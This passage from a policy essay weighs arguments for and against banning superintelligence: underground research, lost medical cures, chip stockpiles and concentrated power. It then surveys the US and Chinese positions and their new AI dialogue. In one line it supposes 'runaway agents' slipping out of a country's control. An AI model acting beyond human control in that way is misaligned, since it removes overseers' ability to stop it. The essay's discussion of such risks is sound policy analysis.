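A ban could also drive research underground, where no evaluator would see it. Under slowing or licensing, companies have some reason to let evaluators in, because they can still sell what they build. The best reply is that an illegal project would be much smaller, because it could not advertise for staff, raise money openly or sell its product. This reply is fairly strong for companies but weaker for governments, which can pay for secret laboratories and protect their staff. Governments could also run secret laboratories under a licensing law.

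The loss of medical benefits is a stronger objection to a ban. Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. Miotti replies that a ban would still allow other AI for science. Nobody knows how many cures those narrower systems could find, so it's worth supposing that they would miss many.

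About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would prevent a tenth of those deaths, each year of delay would lead to 6 million more deaths. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average, counting only people alive today. On these assumptions, that reduction would justify a delay of about 13 years. But a ban that merely handed the work to a less careful developer would not reduce the risk, and any delay would still lead to 6 million deaths a year. The calculation should include lost income too, especially for poor countries, where economic growth also saves lives.

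Another objection is that chips would pile up during a ban. If the world's computing power doubled every year for five years, someone could then train a model with 32 times as much computing power as before. Developers would skip the intermediate models that might have given warning of trouble. A government could respond by restricting new data centres, or by gradually raising the limit on computing power for training when the ban ended. If the limit doubled every six months, developers would take two and a half years to use the extra capacity. Companies would also probably buy fewer chips if they couldn't use them to train better models. These replies work if the ban ends in an orderly way. If a treaty collapsed suddenly, nobody would enforce the gradual limits, and the stockpile would make the race that followed more dangerous.

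Enforcement would also concentrate power. Officials would decide who may own large numbers of chips and which research is legal, and a coalition like Miotti's would impose its decision on countries that never agreed to it. He stresses that he doesn't want a global regulator, but a small group of powerful states might be no easier to hold to account.

Defenders of a ban can answer that whoever controlled a superintelligence would have far more power than any inspector, and that a clear prohibition leaves officials less discretion than licensing does. A licensing authority chooses which companies may sell extremely valuable products, so politicians would have good reason to interfere. In November 2026, President Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). A vague ban would lose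 this advantage, because officials would have to decide case by case what it covers.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

Neither government supports a ban. Trump also opposes pacing and binding rules, according to Rob Wiblin, host of the 80,000 Hours podcast. But his administration is not entirely hands-off. The White House has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December, and Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR would in effect formalise the way the administration already handles new models.

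Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January. If all of them voted to override a veto, they would still need up to 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. Wiblin thinks only another incident at least as shocking as the Hugging Face break-in would produce a two-thirds majority or change Trump's mind. He expects "ban superintelligence" to become the slogan if that happens, because it is easy to explain.

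In September Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on AI. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said it would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The Chinese foreign ministry calls it the China-US AI Dialogue and says its purpose is to exchange views on risks and benefits (The Straits Times, *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*).

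On 10 November, the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two countries to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement "firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) noted that he did not say whether the incident channel was working yet.

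The two presidents met again in Shenzhen at the Asia-Pacific summit of 18 and 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control at all times. Trump said that the technology needed care but that the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*. Officials still had to settle the details of the channel.

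A hotline could stop one country from mistaking the other's runaway agents for a deliberate attack. But neither country could use it to verify that the other wasn't secretly racing, and a ban needs that verification. Sharing test methods might help more, because governments that see the same alarming results are more likely to agree about the risk. A state that thinks the risk is tiny has little reason to sign a ban or keep to one.

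Chips remain a source of mistrust. By May the Commerce Department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Lau and colleagues report that members of both parties now want tighter controls, and that one bill would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Wiblin thinks such controls would give the United States more leverage if it ever wanted a treaty, but Chinese leaders could also take them as proof that it means to win the race.

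Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told reporters before the Shenzhen summit that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump and Xi's next chance to talk is the G20 summit in Florida in December, which Xi plans to attend.
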